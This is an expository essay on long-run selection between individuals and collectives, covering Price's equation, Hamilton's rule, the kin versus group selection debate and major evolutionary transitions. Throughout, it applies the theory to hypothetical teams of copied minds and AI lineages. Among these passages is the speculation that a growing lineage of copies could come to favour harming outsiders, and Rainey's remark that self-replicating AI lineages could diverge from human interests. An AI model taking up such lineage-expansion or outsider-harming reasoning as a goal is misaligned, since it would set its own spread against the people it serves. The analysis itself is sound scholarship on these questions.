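# Individuals and collectives under long-run selection

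## What does it mean for one kind of agent to outcompete another?

Selection is the change in a population that occurs when it contains heritable variants and some survive and multiply better than others. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it does not depend on genes, and other scholars have since applied it to firms, states, customs and software. Over long periods, the kinds of agent that survive and multiply fastest come to make up most of a population and hold most of its resources. These agents can be individuals, such as an animal or a person, or collectives, such as an ant colony, a company or a nation. People have long asked which of the two selection favours in the long run among insects, and have more recently asked the same about organisations and machines.

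Suppose a million independent minds and a million copies of one mind start with equal shares of land, energy and computing hardware. The independent minds trade, quarrel and follow their own plans. The copies act as one, and any copy will give way to another if the group gains. Which side holds more of these resources after ten thousand years? The copies might be emulations, meaning software models of particular human brains that behave as those people would, or artificial minds with no human original. Nobody can yet copy a human mind, but free-living cells and animal bodies have competed in roughly this way for hundreds of millions of years, and sole traders and companies for a few centuries.

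### When selection operates

The usual starting point is a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Members of a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differing success).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations (heredity).

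While all three of Lewontin's conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so customs that children learn from their parents count, as genes do. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can eat are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

The third condition needs correcting. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that success itself need not be heritable. If tall people have more children in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on. The trait does have to be heritable, but offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population.

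This definition is loose enough to include organisations. Firms differ in how they hire, price and borrow, and some go bankrupt sooner than others. A firm passes on its methods when it opens a branch, or when former employees found a new company on the old plan. States differ in their laws and armies, absorb one another, and leave descendants when they found colonies, when regions secede, or when others copy their constitutions. There are only about two hundred states, though, so luck must have a large effect on which ones persist. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) uses "reproductive success" in this wide sense, covering sexual reproduction, the duplication of emulations and the spread of forms of organisation.

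Software is unusual because it can be copied perfectly, which provides heredity but removes variation. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) notes that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, and that many are single entities with no offspring. Designers can add variation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful ones for later generations.

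So the conditions can hold for organisms, firms, states and programs, but whether selection on any of them is strong enough to matter is an empirical question. Lewontin complained that there were too many theories of selection on units other than the single organism and almost no direct evidence for them.

### Individuals, collectives and levels

An individual is an agent that acts as a unit and whose parts reproduce only as parts of the whole, such as a human being. A collective is a set of agents that act together but that an observer could also count separately, such as the partners of a law firm.

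A superorganism is a collective whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. The standard example is an ant colony, and the term goes back to the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who, as *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* recounts, compared a colony's castes to the tissues of a body. Many biologists use the word more strictly. *Superorganismal anisogamy* reserves it for societies with irreversible bodily differences between breeding and non-breeding castes. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, requires only a readiness to die for the group, which is the sense that matters for minds in general. A team of copied minds could meet this definition without castes, since any member could serve as the template for the next thousand copies.

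A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own position. None has ever existed. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible examples, and adds that a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. The term describes only the top of the order, so a singleton need not be the hive mind people tend to picture. It could contain billions of quarrelsome individuals. Superorganisms do not make a world a singleton if they are at war with each other.

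The same entity can be an individual at one level and a collective at another. An ant colony is a collective of ants, but according to *Human societal development* it is also arguably a single individual, with the ants as its mobile cells. Each ant is in turn a collective of cells, whose distant ancestors lived alone. Biologists call it a transition in individuality when units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *Contextual organismality* describes one test of whether a group has made this transition, which is whether selection between groups has become so prevalent that selection within them has stopped. A healthy body roughly passes this test, but a company fails because its employees compete for promotion and leave for better offers. Many cases are possible in between, and *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) treats individuality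 as a matter of degree, which researchers could estimate from measurements over time.

What "winning" could refer to depends on the unit of selection, the thing whose differing success drives the change. Philosophers of biology split this role in two. The replicator makes copies of itself, and the interactor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls it, meets the environment as a cohesive whole. In the case of the million copies, the saved mind is the replicator and the team is the interactor, whereas each of the independent minds is both. The same issue arises for mixed entities. The biologist Paul Rainey has asked when humans together with their AI tools might become one evolutionary unit. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his answer is that the combination itself would have to vary, reproduce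 and transmit its organisation, and that heavy use of the tool is not enough.

### Lasting and spreading

A kind of agent can gain ground because its members last longer or because they make more of themselves. Godfrey-Smith gives an example of each. In the first, nobody reproduces, and type B dies of disease faster than type A, so the survivors are increasingly of type A. He is inclined to call this only a part of natural selection, since nothing passes to a new generation. In the second, every individual splits into exactly two offspring, but type A does so every day and type B every two days. After ten days, one A has 1,024 descendants and one B has 32. Fitness is therefore best understood as the expected rate at which a variant survives and multiplies in a given environment.

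Small differences in rate become enormous given time. Let two kinds of agent start with equal shares, and let one grow at 2.1% a year and the other at 2.0%. After ten thousand years the ratio between them is

$$\left(\frac{1.021}{1.020}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 18{,}000.$$

The faster kind gains share slowly, holding about 52% of the total after a century and about 73% after a thousand years. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves the general result for lineages of programs, where a lineage is all the copies or descendants of one original. If one part of the population has a higher long-run growth factor than the rest, its share tends to 100%, however small its lead. This factor is a geometric average over generations, so crashes weigh heavily. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses 99.9% of its members ends at about half its original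 size.

Even a small yearly risk of destruction makes long-term survival unlikely. An entity with a 0.1% risk each year has a $0.999^{10{,}000}$ chance of lasting ten thousand years, or about one in 22,000. Half of all such entities are gone within 700 years. For even odds of lasting ten thousand years, an entity would need to hold its yearly risk to about 0.007%.

In these examples, the two effects almost cancel. A kind that grows at 2.1% and then loses 0.1% of its members each year has a net growth factor of 1.01998, slightly below that of a safe kind growing at 2.0%. But the effects cancel this way only when members are lost one at a time, and here the million copies differ from the million independent minds. Suppose that neither side reproduces and that both run the 0.1% risk. If the independent minds perish independently, about 45 survive. If one attack or one shared error would destroy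 all the copies together, they have a one in 22,000 chance of surviving. The average number of survivors is the same in both cases, but the copies will typically all be gone. If both sides can reproduce, either can replace scattered losses, but neither can recover from losing every member. A closely coordinated collective therefore needs both a growth advantage and a way to avoid dying all at once, such as spreading out or keeping backups that would survive any single failure.

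### Two ways of losing

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can be "outcompeted". In the first, the fitter kind gradually acquires the other's resources until the other has none left and goes extinct. In the second, the losing kind survives indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, but its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling.

The growth example above is a case of the second sense. The 2.0% kind never shrinks, but it ends with one part in 18,000. If the two kinds competed in the same way for a fixed stock of resources that supports a million minds, that share would support about 55 of them. After another five thousand years at the same rate, it would be too small to support one. Which sense applies depends on whether new resources keep turning up and whether the slower kind can keep what it already has. Bostrom doubts that it could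 keep it forever. He also thinks that even the milder outcome would be a disaster if the losers were the agents whose lives had value, because the winners would have taken everything else those agents might have used.

Mathematical work can mislead on this point. When Harris writes that a lineage "dies out", he means that its share of the population tends to zero, which can happen even while its numbers grow every year. Share is the right measure of who will control the future, but a member of the slower-growing kind has most reason to care whether its kind survives at all, even with a small share.

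### Why the extrapolation breaks

The ten-thousand-year figures are not forecasts, because exponential growth would have to stop long before then. At 2% a year, anything multiplies by about $10^{86}$ over that time, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom notes that even expansion in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. The faster kind would still reach a ratio of 18,000 to 1 only if it kept the same relative edge once there was no empty space left to fill. It might not, because an agent that fills space quickly may be poor at holding it.

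The growth advantage also has to last long enough to outweigh chance. If the yearly difference in growth varies randomly around its average by about five percentage points, the slower kind still has a more than one-in-four chance of being ahead after a thousand years, and about a one-in-forty chance after ten thousand.

When the environment changes, past winners can lose their lead quickly. In Lo and Zhao's model, each member of a lineage bets on one of two states of the world, every member faces the same state, and only those who bet correctly reproduce. The lineage grows fastest when the fraction betting on each state equals that state's probability. If a lineage has adapted to odds of 90 to 10 and the odds shift to even, then by their formula its typical growth factor falls to 60% of that of a lineage adapted to the new odds. At that rate, it would lose a lead of 18,000 to 1 in about twenty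 generations. A lineage whose members all bet on one state dies out the first time the other occurs. A million copies who all judge alike face this risk, although copies who coordinate well could agree to split their bets.

Slower-growing agents can also imitate faster ones. Bostrom observes that a stagnating state may adopt its neighbours' technology or reform itself on their model. If the slower kind in the growth example needs a thousand years to copy whatever gives the faster kind its extra 0.1%, the ratio stops growing at 2.7 to 1. If it needs a century, the ratio hardly changes. An advantage lasts only as long as rivals cannot copy it, so a machine or a technique is a weaker basis for lasting dominance than, for example, a disposition to self-sacrifice that rivals do not share. Imitation also makes it harder to say which kind has won. If the independent minds start to organise themselves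 as the copies do, the collective form has succeeded even though the copies' lineage has not taken over.

Intelligent agents can anticipate selection. Bacteria adapt only as a better variant appears and spreads, which Lo and Zhao show can take arbitrarily long when the variant starts out rare. Agents that learn and pass on what they have learned can adapt without this delay, and agents that test many variants of themselves adapt faster still, provided they learn well enough. Bostrom argues that foresight can also speed selection up, because powers that expect to lose if they keep spending on what they enjoy may cut that spending long before any rival overtakes them. An outcome that might have taken ages then arrives almost at once. Foresight can also counteract selection, when agents form binding alliances and tax or ban the traits that would otherwise win. Bostrom thinks this requires a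 singleton, because a single country that tried it would only handicap itself against the others.

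## When does selection favour the group over its members?

A trait can help a group and still become less common within it. Suppose some members of a group share what they produce and others keep theirs. A group with many sharers grows quickly because every member benefits from the sharing. But within the group, those who keep everything leave more descendants, because they receive from the sharers and give up nothing. Biologists call the sharers cooperators, or altruists if they give up more than they get back, and the others defectors. Cooperators become more common in the whole population only if the growth of cooperative groups outweighs the cooperators' losses within them.

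Many biologists of the early twentieth century overlooked this conflict. They tended to assume that what was good for an animal was also good for its group and species, and that a trait could spread for the good of the species even if it harmed its bearers (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). The usual method for weighing a trait's effects on individuals against its effects on groups comes from George Price.

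### The Price equation at two levels

Price's equation gives the change in the average of a trait between parents and offspring. For a population divided into groups, it can take this form:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar p \;=\; \operatorname{Cov}(w_j,\,p_j)\;+\;\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_j(w_{ij},\,z_{ij})\big]$$

- $\bar p$ is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and $\Delta\bar p$ is the change in that share over one generation.
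- $\bar w$ is mean fitness, here the average number of offspring per member.
- $w_j$ is the average fitness of the members of group $j$, and $p_j$ is that group's share of cooperators.
- $w_{ij}$ is the fitness of member $i$ of group $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is that member's type: 1 for a cooperator, 0 for a defector.
- Cov is covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. $\operatorname{Cov}_j$ is the covariance among the members of group $j$ alone.
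- E is an average over groups, with larger groups counting for more.

The covariance across groups is positive when groups with more cooperators have fitter members on average. The average covariance within groups is negative when cooperators are less fit than their groupmates. The full equation also includes a term for systematic differences between offspring and their parents, which is zero if everyone breeds true.

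Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80% cooperators in group A and 20% in group B. If $p$ is the group's share of cooperators, a defector has fitness $1 + p$ and a cooperator has fitness $0.8 + p$.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors at the start | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 100 and 100 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 on average |
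| Fitness of a defector | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 on average |
| Offspring of cooperators | 128 | 20 | 148 |
| Offspring of defectors | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Cooperators' share afterwards | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. A defector always has 0.2 more offspring than a cooperator in the same group, but most cooperators live in the group where everyone does well.

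The equation splits the result into a between-group part and a within-group part. Average fitness is 1.64 in group A and 1.16 in group B, 0.24 above and below the mean of 1.4. The groups' shares of cooperators are 0.8 and 0.2, 0.3 above and below the mean of 0.5. The between-group part is therefore $0.24 \times 0.3 = +0.072$. Inside each group, the variance in type is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ and cooperators have 0.2 fewer offspring than non-cooperators, so the within-group part is $-0.2 \times 0.16 = -0.032$. The sum is 0.040. Dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.4 gives 0.0286, the rise from 50% to 52.9%.

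The between-group part does not always outweigh the within-group part. If the groups had started with 70% and 30% cooperators, the between-group part would have been +0.032 and the within-group part −0.042, and the share of cooperators would have fallen to 49.3%.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had approached the same problem from the side of the individual. His rule, from 1964, is that selection favours a social behaviour if

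$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the one who performs it, $b$ is the benefit to those who receive it, and $r$ is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more alike two interacting agents are, in a heritable trait, than two drawn at random from the population. Relatives resemble each other because they share ancestors, so biologists call this process kin selection. But ancestry is only the commonest cause of resemblance. Hamilton soon saw that any other cause would do as well, as Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, note in their review of the field.

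In the example, the cost is 0.2. One cooperator raises the group's share of cooperators by a hundredth, which adds 0.01 to the fitness of each of 100 members, so the benefit is 1 in total. To find the relatedness, compare the company that each type keeps. The average cooperator lives in a group with 68% cooperators and the average defector in a group with 32%, and the difference is 0.36. Since $0.36 \times 1$ exceeds 0.2, Hamilton's rule also implies that cooperators will increase. The size of the effect agrees too: $rb - c = 0.16$, and multiplying by the population's variance in type, 0.25, gives 0.040 again. (Cooperators get back a hundredth of their own gift. Treating this as a discount on the cost changes the three numbers slightly and leaves the answer the same.)

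*Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution*, a modelling paper, rearranges one account into the other by writing the between-group part as $(b-c)r$ and the within-group part as $-c(1-r)$. With the numbers above and the variance of 0.25, these are +0.072 and −0.032. Here $r$ is relatedness, the fraction of the population's variation that lies between groups. When $r$ is 1, all the variation lies between groups, so members have nothing to gain at each other's expense. When $r$ is 0, every group has the same mix and only the competition inside groups matters. In the example, the two parts cancel when $r$ is 0.2.

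### Why the gain fades

If the two groups continue for more generations, with no limit on their growth and no movement between them, the overall share of cooperators climbs to 60% after five generations because group A is outgrowing group B. By then group A makes up 86% of the population, so its faster growth can do little more to raise the overall share of cooperators, who have been losing ground within group A since the start. Their overall share drops below 50% in the eleventh generation and below 20% by the twentieth, and defectors eventually take over completely.

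Cooperation lasts only if something keeps recreating the differences between groups. If relatedness returned to 0.36 every generation, cooperators would pass 99% in under fifty generations. Breaking up all the groups and forming new ones can recreate these differences, and models in which members periodically mix in a common pool helped revive interest in group selection in the 1970s. But if groups of 100 were drawn at random from the pool, they would all have nearly the same mix, with a relatedness of about 0.01, and cooperators would lose. For cooperators to win, they need to find each other, or new groups need to start with very few members.

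### Groups that reproduce

Group A does well in the example by having more members, but it never founds another group. This is one of two processes that biologists call "group selection". Kramer and Meunier call it multilevel selection 1. Groups are the setting in which members compete, and a group's fitness is the average or total fitness of its members. In multilevel selection 2, groups themselves split, die out and found new groups. A group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it produces, and the process changes how common different kinds of group are.

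A group can do better under multilevel selection 1, which counts its members' offspring, without doing better under multilevel selection 2, which counts the new groups it produces. Kramer and Meunier illustrate this with animals that live in pairs. Each animal would normally have three offspring, but an altruist gives up one of these to provide its partner with four more. Two altruists together have twelve offspring, a mixed pair has nine, of which the altruist has only two, and two non-altruists have six. If each pair's offspring then form exactly one new group, the pairs differ greatly in number of offspring but not in number of new groups. An ant colony could likewise double its workers without ever sending out a queen to found another colony.

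A lasting collective needs multilevel selection 2. Selection can improve the way a group is organised, such as how it assigns tasks or deals with cheats, only if groups have descendants that resemble them. Reproduction by groups also supplies the renewal that the worked example lacks, provided that groups of defectors die out or found fewer daughters. Cooperators become a minority in group A by the eleventh generation, so a group like it would have to found daughters before then, and from few enough founders that some daughters are nearly free of defectors. A single collective could survive for a very long time without reproducing, but its design would then depend on luck or foresight.

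Kramer and Meunier describe transitions in individuality as a shift over time from multilevel selection 1 to 2. The problems a group must solve during this shift depend on whether its members are related. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which relatives combine, like the cells of an animal body, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners combine, like the microbes that merged to produce complex cells. Relatives have to evolve a regulated life cycle and a way of reproducing as a group, while unrelated partners have to align their reproductive interests and come to be inherited together.

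### What shifts the balance towards the group

The simplest way to raise relatedness is to start each group from few founders. If $N$ founders, drawn at random from a large population, contribute equally to a group, relatedness within it is $1/N$. With the costs and benefits in the example, cooperators break even at five founders and gain at four or fewer. A group with one founder has a relatedness of 1. Most animal bodies begin this way, as a single fertilised egg.

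A team of exact copies also starts with a relatedness of 1, which falls only as the copies diverge in heritable ways. Two copies that spend a year on different work will have different memories, but this lowers their relatedness only if copies made from them inherit the difference. If the team makes every new member from the original file, relatedness stays at 1, but new members start without what earlier ones learned. If it duplicates members that have been running for years, the new members inherit their skills along with any changes in their loyalty.

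Overall similarity does not protect the team either, because only similarity in the trait under selection matters. Kramer and Meunier point out that altruists lose out even to genetically very similar partners if those partners lack the altruism. Two copies could agree on a million matters and differ only in whether they would make a sacrifice for the team. If one copy in a team of 100 became a defector, with the fitnesses of the worked example, its descendants would make up half the team after about forty generations. If the team restarts from one randomly chosen member before the defectors have multiplied much, it will probably lose them. If the chosen member is a defector, the new team will be all defectors, with an average fitness of 1.0, competing with teams of cooperators at 1.8. Restarting from one member moves the variation from inside teams to between them, where selection works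 against defectors.

Starting as a clone does not permanently protect a group from conflict among its members. The cells of an animal begin as near-perfect copies of one another, and some still turn cancerous. Rainey notes that in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several marine bivalves, tumour cells have even become able to spread from one animal to another. They have lived on for many generations as independent lineages, harming animals like the ones they came from.

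High relatedness inside a lineage can also mean negative relatedness to everyone else. Gardner credits Price's equation with revealing that relatedness can be negative, when two agents are less alike than a random pair, and that selection can then favour harming others even at a loss to oneself. If copies of one mind make up half of a population and are unlike everyone else in it, their relatedness to an outsider is −1, and selection favours harming outsiders whenever the victim loses more than the attacker. If the copies make up a thousandth of the population, their relatedness to an outsider is about −0.001, and selection almost never favours such attacks. A lineage of copies might therefore become more dangerous to its neighbours as it grows.

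Policing lowers the gain from defecting. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs that other workers lay. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.15 on every defector would cut the advantage of defecting from 0.2 to 0.05, and cooperation would spread at any relatedness above 0.05. With a penalty of more than 0.2, cooperation would spread even among strangers. But punishing defectors takes effort, and members who leave it to others gain a smaller advantage of the same kind, so policing works best where it takes little effort. It might take little effort among copies, because a team could detect every change by comparing a running copy with the saved original. It would be harder to tell which changes are harmful, since any copy that has learned something will differ from the original.

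Members of a group cannot increase their share of descendants by defecting, even when they differ, if they can reproduce only through a common channel such as a queen or a germ line. This is mostly true of the genes in a body, because each copy of a gene has an even chance of entering any given egg or sperm. If groups A and B allotted their offspring equally among members, cooperators would stay at 80% and 20% within the groups, and their overall share would rise to 55.1% instead of 52.9%. A team of copies would get the same benefit if its members had no influence over which of them it duplicated, but would lose it if the busiest or most persuasive copies could win extra duplicates.

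Unrelated partners have to rely on shared reproduction and policing. A team assembled from copies of many different minds would be in this position, and a partnership between people and AI systems might be too. Rainey expects that if AI lineages replicated on their own and became tied to humans, the interests of the two could diverge unless policing, sanctions or partner choice kept them aligned.

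Division of labour raises the benefit of belonging to a group and lowers what a member could gain alone. A liver cell contributes much to a body and dies outside it. This dependence grows over time, making a return to independent life harder. Copies would also gain from specialising, but they would depend less on the group, since anyone with the original file could use it to turn a specialist back into a generalist. Division of labour would therefore hold a team of copies together less firmly than it holds a body's cells together, unless the team also divided up access to hardware, data or permissions.

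Low migration between groups keeps similar individuals together. Suppose that random members of the whole population replace a quarter of each group in the example before anyone interacts. The shares of cooperators become 72.5% and 27.5%, relatedness drops from 0.36 to 0.20, and almost all of the cooperators' advantage disappears. But staying put also has a drawback, because a productive group needs somewhere to send its extra members. If a shortage of space cut both groups back to 100 members at the end of the generation, the overall share of cooperators would be 47.6%, less than they started with. Cooperation therefore does best in groups that admit few outsiders but can still expand or found colonies elsewhere. Copies could meet both conditions, because they could move instantly to any computer that would run them, and a team that accepted only copies of its own original would have a relatedness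 near 1 wherever its members went.

### The dispute over kin and group selection

Hamilton's rule and the two-level Price equation gave the same numbers throughout the example. Many biologists think this holds generally and regard kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process, though the theories began as rivals. In the 1960s kin selection helped to discredit group selection among biologists, and Hamilton himself had also rejected it. Prosocial World (2022) reprints Hamilton's recollection of telephoning Price, some months before Price died, to say that a group-level version of the equation had given Hamilton a far better understanding of the subject.

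Gardner argues that kin selection and group selection are equivalent. Natural selection on a trait is the covariance between the trait and fitness across all individuals. Kin selection theorists use regression to split this covariance into the effect of an individual's own trait and the effect of its partners' traits. Group selection theorists split it into a part between groups and a part within them. Both splits must add up to the same total, so Gardner concludes that the decades-long dispute between biologists had little substance.

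Critics reply that the two accounts apply to different cases. Kramer and Meunier point out that the two-level equation applies only to multilevel selection 1, and only if every individual belongs to exactly one group, whereas kin selection theory can also handle overlapping networks. But they also report an argument by the mathematician Burton Simon and colleagues that kin selection theory cannot track groups that split, merge and die at different times. The two methods may give the same results between two such events but different results over the long run. This second objection is more serious for the question of which collectives last, because whole groups succeed by splitting and fail by dying out.

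Another objection is that the Price equation can give a between-group part even when the group has no causal effect on fitness. If a trait adds 0.1 to its bearer's fitness and affects nobody else, the between-group part for groups A and B is still +0.009, simply because the bearers are clustered. Under an alternative method, contextual analysis, there is group selection only if the group still makes a difference after allowing for each individual's own trait. But this method finds group selection even where all groups are equally productive and members merely compete for rank. Gardner also objects that contextual analysis treats the individual as the unit of selection throughout, and so does not measure group selection in the traditional sense.

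Frank (2013), in *History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, considers such disagreements unavoidable because a total effect can always be divided into causes in more than one way. He sees group selection as one such division, with some advantages and significant limitations. Kramer and Meunier suggest choosing the description that fits the case. Kin selection suits pairs of relatives that meet briefly, while group selection suits cases where fitness belongs primarily to the whole group and members prosper or fail with it. This helps explain why researchers who study transitions in individuality accepted group selection sooner than those who study animal behaviour. Kramer and Meunier also conclude that if the theories are equivalent, evidence for one cannot be evidence against the other.

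Supporters of group selection disagree about whether it produces group adaptations, meaning traits shaped to maximise the success of the group as a whole. By the strict standard that kin selection theorists use, only groups whose members have no conflicts, or whose conflicts are completely suppressed, can have such adaptations. Clonal groups qualify, and so would a team of copies that had not diverged. Multilevel theorists often also count traits that are a compromise between the interests of the group and its members, if selection between groups did most to shape them. They regard policing as a group adaptation, whereas on the stricter view it is something a group needs before it can have group adaptations.

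The economist Matthijs van Veelen denies the equivalence on mathematical grounds. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), he argues that Hamilton's rule works as long as each cooperator makes the same difference however many others there are. The worked example meets this condition. If cooperation brings a benefit only once enough members cooperate, there may be no meaningful costs and benefits for which the rule always gives the right answer. Defenders can always calculate a $b$ and a $c$ that fit afterwards, but van Veelen regards this as reverse engineering. He adds that much of the evidence on whether selection between cultures shaped human behaviour can be judged without mentioning relatedness. Kramer and Meunier reply that his earlier work compared a narrow form of kin selection theory with a general form of group selection theory, and so did not disprove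 the equivalence of the general forms.

Van Veelen's later paper, *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), partly settles this dispute. It derives a family of rules, one for each way in which fitness can depend on one's own behaviour and one's partner's. All of them, including the classical rule, give the correct direction of selection. But a rule describes how fitness actually depends on behaviour only if it has a term for every effect present. If it has too few terms, the calculated costs and benefits change whenever the make-up of the population does. Gardner's side is therefore correct that the classical rule always holds, but this is a poor reason to prefer it, as van Veelen's side argues.

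The difference matters for how cooperation gets started. Suppose that agents meet in pairs, that cooperating costs 0.2, and that a cooperator gains 0.5 only if the partner cooperates too. A cooperator's chance of meeting another is $r + (1-r)\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is again the share of cooperators in the population. Cooperation therefore spreads if

$$0.5\,\big[r + (1-r)\bar p\big] > 0.2.$$

When unrelated individuals pair up at random, cooperators increase only if they already exceed 40% of the population, and below that they die out. At a relatedness of 0.25 the threshold falls to 20%, and at 0.4 or above there is no threshold. Two copies of one cooperative mind could start cooperation in a population of defectors if they dealt only with each other.

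## In the history of life, when have collectives displaced individuals?

Cooperation is common in nature, but groups have rarely become so closely bound that their members can no longer reproduce outside them. Wolves hunt in packs and many bacteria share enzymes, but a wolf can leave to breed elsewhere and a bacterium can divide alone.

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry collected these events in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Their list also included the origins of sex and language, because they were interested in any change in how living things store and pass on information. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) keeps only the transitions in individuality. Besides the loss of independent reproduction, it requires that conflict inside the group be slight enough for the group to act as if it had a single purpose.

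Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants pass this test, but many other impressive societies fail. Social aphids have little conflict but aren't mutually dependent, because their queens can breed without the soldiers. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* depend on one another but have too much conflict. In West and colleagues' table, humans meet neither condition.

| Transition | What joined | What the lower unit gave up |
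|---|---|---|
| Genes into chromosomes | Molecules that copied themselves separately | Copying itself at its own pace |
| Microbes into complex cells | An archaeon and a bacterium, whose descendants are the mitochondria that supply the cell's energy | Life outside the cell, and most of its genes (human mitochondria keep 37) |
| Cells into bodies | Usually the descendants of one cell | For most cells, any descendants that outlive the body |
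| Insects into colonies | A mother and her offspring | For workers, mating and often all reproduction; for the queens of some species, the ability to raise young without workers |

### Groups that start from one cell or one pair

Cells can form a group by staying attached after they divide, which makes the group a clone, or by gathering from different places, which can bring unrelated cells together. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 149 species that form clonal groups with 19 whose cells gather. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages and none of the five gathering lineages had become obligately multicellular, meaning that their species can complete the life cycle only as many-celled organisms. If nine of the 17 lineages were picked at random, the chance that all nine would be clonal is about 0.9%.

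Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups averaged about 100 times as many cells, but this difference was not statistically significant because there were so few independent origins to compare.

The best-known species that form groups by gathering separate cells are slime moulds such as *Dictyostelium*. Their cells live alone in the soil until food runs out, then crawl together and build a stalk topped with spores. The cells in the stalk die. Relatedness in such groups can reach 0.98, but no lineage that forms groups this way has become obligately multicellular.

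Gathering lineages also tend to arise on land and clonal ones in water, which complicates the comparison. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, compared 14 independent origins of multicellular life. All eight origins in water produced clonal groups, compared with two of the six on land. Six of the eight aquatic lineages became obligately multicellular, compared with one on land. The biologist John Tyler Bonner had suggested that cells in water have to stay attached to live in groups because currents carry loose cells apart. With only 14 cases, it is hard to separate the effect of clonality from that of water. But the fungi, the one land lineage that became obligately multicellular, are also one of the two clonal lineages on land. The other, the plasmodial slime moulds, did not become obligately multicellular, so clonality is not enough by itself.

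In sexual animals, the nearest equivalent to a clone is a family with one mother and one father. A young female in such a family has an average relatedness of one half to her full siblings, the same as to her own offspring. She therefore loses nothing by raising siblings instead, and even a small gain in efficiency favours staying to help. If her mother has mated equally with two males, her average relatedness to siblings drops to three-eighths, and she must raise four siblings to pass on as many copies of her genes as she would by raising three offspring. A large enough benefit could still make helping worthwhile, but West and colleagues argue that it could not complete a transition, because a helper would still be more closely related to her own offspring than to the young she helps to raise, so her interests would not fully match those of the group.

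In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (2008), Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues studied eusocial ants, bees and wasps, species in which some individuals help to raise siblings instead of breeding. They used the mating habits of 267 living species and their family tree to infer how often ancestral females had mated. In all eight eusocial lineages for which they had data, the ancestral queen had mated with one male. Queens that mate with more than two males, such as honeybee queens, occur only where workers have lost the ability to mate and so can no longer found their own colonies. Multiple mating reduced relatedness in these colonies only after workers had lost that ability.

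Critics accept that the ancestors were monogamous but dispute what this proves. According to *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, most ancestral species in this part of the evolutionary tree seem to have been monogamous, so it is no surprise that the ancestors of the eusocial ones were too. The entomologist E. O. Wilson similarly told Scientific American that the study left out many lineages that never became eusocial. In the simulations in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation* (Nonacs 2011), multiple mating often made helping spread faster, because a more varied brood is more likely to include at least one helper.

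*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025), which models paper wasps, falls between the two sides. In the model, colonies with workers could evolve even if queens had two or three mates, provided that the colonies were productive enough. At the productivity measured in *Polistes gallicus*, they could evolve only under single mating. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, replies to another such model that multiple mating is only a fringe phenomenon in the bee and wasp groups concerned. This answers models with promiscuous ancestors well, but it also strengthens the objection that monogamy was common everywhere. Better evidence comes from birds and mammals, where multiple mating and cooperation often occur together. West and colleagues report that none of these multiply mating species has made the transition.

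### Breeding groups on purpose

Comparisons of living species cannot show a transition under way, so biologists have tried to produce its early steps themselves. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, had a practical reason to do so, because hens in shared cages often injure and kill each other, and farmers trim their beaks to prevent it. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which he housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens living alone (9.1%). Most of this improvement came by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year.

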